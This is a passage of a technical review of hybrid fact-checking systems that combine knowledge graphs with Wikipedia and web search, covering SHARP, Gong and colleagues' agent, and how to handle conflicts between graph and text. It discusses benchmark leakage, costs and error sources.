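Evidence that a model generates from memory can also be false. Li, Li and colleagues examined 50 errors each on HoVer and FEVEROUS, with GPT-4o as the verifier. Invented evidence caused 52% of the errors on HoVer and 22% on FEVEROUS. A verifier can't easily distinguish invented evidence from the summary of real sources, so a system that uses evidence from memory should at least label it.

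The paper doesn't report token use or running time. Every claim needs both searches, a summary and the extra evidence, even when a single triple would settle it. Li, Li and colleagues note that looking up every entity in a claim can lead to too many graph searches.

### SHARP: an agent with five tools

An agent can avoid paying for both sources every time by choosing where to look next. SHARP, from *Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification*, checks single triples instead of sentences, so it skips the step of turning a claim into triples. The model, Qwen3-Max, first receives the three most similar cases from a collection of 200 worked examples and writes a plan. It then calls one tool at a time:

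| Tool | What it returns | Example for (Ada Holm, birthPlace, Bergen) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What an entity or relation means, and the types a relation allows | *birthPlace* joins a person to a place |
| Neighbour | Up to 20 related entities | Holm's employer and school |
| Path | Up to 20 paths of one to three hops | Holm attended a school in Bergen |
| Wikipedia | An article summary, or sentences that mention both entities | "Holm was born in Bergen" |
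| Web search | Five snippets | A local newspaper's profile of Holm |

No fixed rule governs when the model switches from graph to text. The model stops when it considers the evidence sufficient, or after ten turns, when a final prompt forces a verdict. If the search has found nothing useful by then, the prompt instructs the model to fall back on its first impression. The model usually started with the graph. It followed 60% of neighbour searches with a Wikipedia search, and 49% of path searches with a web search.

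SHARP's accuracy was 87.1% on FB15K-237, a sample of Freebase, and 93.6% on Wikidata5M-Ind, whose test entities don't appear in its training data. Each figure is an average over three sets of 1,000 triples, half of them true. The researchers made the false triples by replacing an entity with another of the same type, and removed any that turned out to be true.

A type check should therefore catch few of these errors, but some types are so broad that a false triple can still be easy to spot. One false triple states that Kemp's thicket rat has *Gliricidia*, a genus of plants, as its parent taxon. It would pass a simple type check because both are taxa. Real errors in a graph are often harder to spot than this one.

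### How the tested triple can leak back in

As in the Knowledge Linker experiments, SHARP's tests hide the triple being checked. A filter removes the triple, its reverse, and any version that uses other names for the same entities from the results of the neighbour and path tools. The fact can still appear in Wikipedia or on the web, which the paper treats as legitimate evidence. This is reasonable for measuring how well an agent can verify a fact with public sources, but it means that only the text tools can return the answer directly.

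The filter may also reveal the answer. If the test triple is the true one, (Ada Holm, birthPlace, Bergen), the filter hides it and the neighbour tool shows no birthplace. If the test triple is (Ada Holm, birthPlace, Stockholm), the graph has no such triple to hide, so the tool can show that she was born in Bergen. The tool could reveal the correct value for many of the benchmark's false triples. In a graph with a real error, Stockholm would usually have replaced Bergen, so the tool would show no birthplace. The paper doesn't report how often the model used such clues, but they could make the scores higher than they would be on real errors.

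This also affects the results when the researchers removed parts of the system:

| Version | FB15K-237 | Wikidata5M-Ind |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| No worked examples | 81.0% | 86.8% |
| No graph tools | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| No plan | 77.9% | 79.1% |
| No Wikipedia or web | 75.7% | 80.5% |

Both sources clearly contributed. Removing the text hurt performance slightly more than removing the graph, but because of the filter, this difference can't show which source is better evidence.

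The paper also compares SHARP with standard retrieval that uses the same sources and search software, but in a single pass. With three models and on both benchmarks, standard retrieval beat answering from the model's memory, and SHARP beat standard retrieval. Access to more sources therefore can't explain SHARP's whole advantage. Extra computation might, because SHARP could take up to ten turns and the researchers didn't match the number of model calls or tokens.

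On FB15K-237, SHARP averaged 9.8 interactions, about 23,000 input tokens and 2,300 output tokens per triple, at a cost of $0.011. On Wikidata5M-Ind, it averaged 6.6 interactions and cost $0.006 per triple. The reported times of 1.86 and 1.26 seconds per triple come from running 50 checks at once. If 50 checks were always running, each took about 93 seconds on FB15K-237 and 63 seconds on Wikidata5M-Ind. At these rates, checking a million triples would cost between $6,000 and $11,000, so the paper recommends using SHARP selectively or with human supervision.

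The researchers reviewed 100 triples that SHARP had judged correctly and found its evidence sufficient for only 85. For the other 15, the model presumably relied on memory or guessed correctly.

### Searching the web when the graph runs out

The system by Gong and colleagues is more flexible than the graph-first design but less flexible than a free agent. It always starts with Wikidata, where it keeps the four most relevant relations at each hop. GPT-4o then decides whether to give a verdict, search one hop further or search the web.

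The system filters web evidence using a word-overlap ranking and a check by a language model. It then converts the remaining sentences into triples and adds them to the retrieved graph, or attaches them as notes to entities already there. It treats Wikidata's triples as more reliable and web evidence as a supplement.

Gong and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, with two verdicts, on four datasets:

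| Version | FEVER | HoVer | LIAR-New | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 72.3 | 56.3 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| Web only | 79.6 | 66.2 | 68.9 | 72.4 |
| Both, with no agent | 85.4 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 69.4 |
| Both, with an agent | 89.1 | 67.9 | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Both, with an agent and tuned prompts | 91.9 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

The graph helped a great deal on FEVER but very little on AVeriTeC's real claims. On AVeriTeC, adding the graph to web search lowered the score by three points, and the full system scored only 0.8 points higher than web search alone. This would make sense if Wikidata covers encyclopedic facts well and news claims poorly. The prompts also favour FEVER and HoVer, since the researchers tuned them on 150 separate claims from those two datasets. They didn't test an agent that could search only the web, so some of the gain over web search may come from the agent rather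 than the graph.

The comparison with other systems is uncertain because the paper reports two different scores for the full system on both HoVer and LIAR-New. The main results give 72.8 on HoVer and 81.3 on LIAR-New, while the table gives 69.8 and 70.8. FIRE, which searches the web repeatedly, scored 67.0 on HoVer and 72.8 on LIAR-New, so the full system is either well ahead of FIRE on LIAR-New or slightly behind it.

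Letting the agent decide did not remove the main weakness of the graph-first design. On FEVER, 64.8% of the system's errors came from verdicts it gave after reading only the first set of triples. These errors affected about 5% of all claims, close to the estimate for Kolli and colleagues' system. On the other three datasets, such verdicts accounted for 15% to 20% of errors. Most errors there followed a web search that the agent had requested because the graph was insufficient. The paper doesn't break down correct verdicts in the same way, so it's unclear whether the search itself made errors more likely.

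The graph search also takes a lot of computation. With the chosen settings of four relations and four hops, it can require up to 16 database queries and 21 model calls before any web search.

### When the graph and the text disagree

Suppose the claim is that Lars Dahl is the director of the Riverside Library. The graph has a triple that matches the claim, but the library announced a new director on its website last month. The triple is *stale*, meaning that it was true when someone added it but is now out of date.

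Kolli and colleagues' system would accept the claim without searching the web. Gong and colleagues' agent might do the same, and if it did search, it would still treat the stale triple as the more reliable evidence. In IMRRF, GPT-4o would receive both facts but could leave either one out of the summary, so the verifier might have no evidence of the conflict. SHARP would have to resolve the conflict itself. The paper attributes 11 of SHARP's 128 errors on one FB15K-237 test set, and 5 of its 63 errors on one Wikidata5M-Ind test set, to mismatches between the graph and the text.

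The graph is sometimes the more up-to-date source. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026) compared answers from Wikipedia tables with answers from Wikidata. For the date of the finale of the series *Designated Survivor*, the table-based answer was May 2018, when the show seemed to have ended after two seasons. Wikidata had June 2019, the end of the third season.

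Many mismatches between sources aren't errors. Wikipedia gave Dakar's elevation as 22 metres and Wikidata gave it as 10, possibly because the measurements come from different parts of the city. For the film *Chariots of Fire*, one source gave the year 1981 and the other gave release dates for several countries. A checker that counted every difference as a contradiction would refute many true claims.

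*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) therefore argues that a system should handle a conflict according to its cause. The prompt in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) separates conflicts due to outdated information from those due to misinformation. This distinction matters in the case of the library's director, where the system should prefer the newer source even if the older one is usually more reliable. The system needs dates to apply this distinction. Wikidata can record when a fact started and stopped being true, but a plain triple doesn't include those dates.

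Language models don't weigh the two sources evenly. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, gave models 802 single-hop questions with both triples and passages, either of which was enough to answer. They then made one source false by replacing the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. This was question answering, not fact-checking, and the scores are F1:

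| Model | Both sources correct | False triples, correct passages | False passages, correct triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90.2 | 46.7 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 54.4 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0 | 21.9 | 76.2 |

False triples misled all nine general-purpose models in the comparison more than false passages did. A triple states its fact in a few words, which may make it look more authoritative. When a triple and a passage conflicted, asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes shifted the models' preference towards the passage, which could change the outcome.

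Zhao and colleagues got better answers from most models by splitting the task into two steps. The model first lists every answer that either source supports, with an explanation for each, and then chooses. On questions that needed both sources and had misleading triples, this raised GPT-4o's F1 by a relative 20%. A fact-checker could similarly write out what the graph and the text each imply before giving a verdict.

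### Why no fixed rule settles every conflict

In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) show why deciding in advance which source to trust, though simpler, can't work everywhere. They studied conflicts between graph evidence and a model's own memory in question answering, but their argument also applies to conflicts between a graph and a text collection.

Give a system 1 point for a correct verdict, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. Let π be the share of cases in which the graph is right. The average score of any fixed rule is then

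S = π · S_right + (1 − π) · S_wrong

where S_right is the rule's average score when the graph is right and S_wrong its average when the graph is wrong. A rule that always follows the graph scores 1 and −1, so its average is 2π − 1. If the graph is right in 90% of conflicts, the rule averages 0.8. If it is right in only 40%, the average is −0.2, and the system would do better to decline every time. A rule that always follows the text has the same problem whenever the text is the less reliable source.

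The results on GRACE, the benchmark with altered graphs, fit this argument. Scores are the number of correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the graph or left the choice to the model scored between 64 and 72 when the graph was right, and between −74 and −57 when it contained a wrong answer.

Measuring how strongly the sources disagree can reveal a conflict, but it doesn't show which source to believe. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, one such measure rose when the graph was wrong. But among those cases, its average was nearly the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367).

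Pham and Tran instead estimate a probability for each candidate answer, using evidence about each source and a stated value of π. Their system answers only if the best candidate's probability is above one half. It scored 45.3 overall, compared with 29.4 for the best alternative. However, they gave the system the true value of π, which a fact-checker would have to estimate from conflicts that people had already resolved. The gains also disappeared on questions where the model had no useful knowledge of its own.

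None of the four hybrid systems estimates π separately for each relation, though doing so would make sense for fact-checking. A graph's record of someone's birthplace doesn't go out of date, but its record of a library's director can be wrong within a year.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't show which source is right. The SHARP paper recommends that a deployed system abstain in these cases and pass the triple to a human curator, although its benchmark requires a verdict of true or false. None of the four systems can return AVeriTeC's label for conflicting evidence, and Gong and colleagues merged ambiguous cases into "refuted" for their tests.
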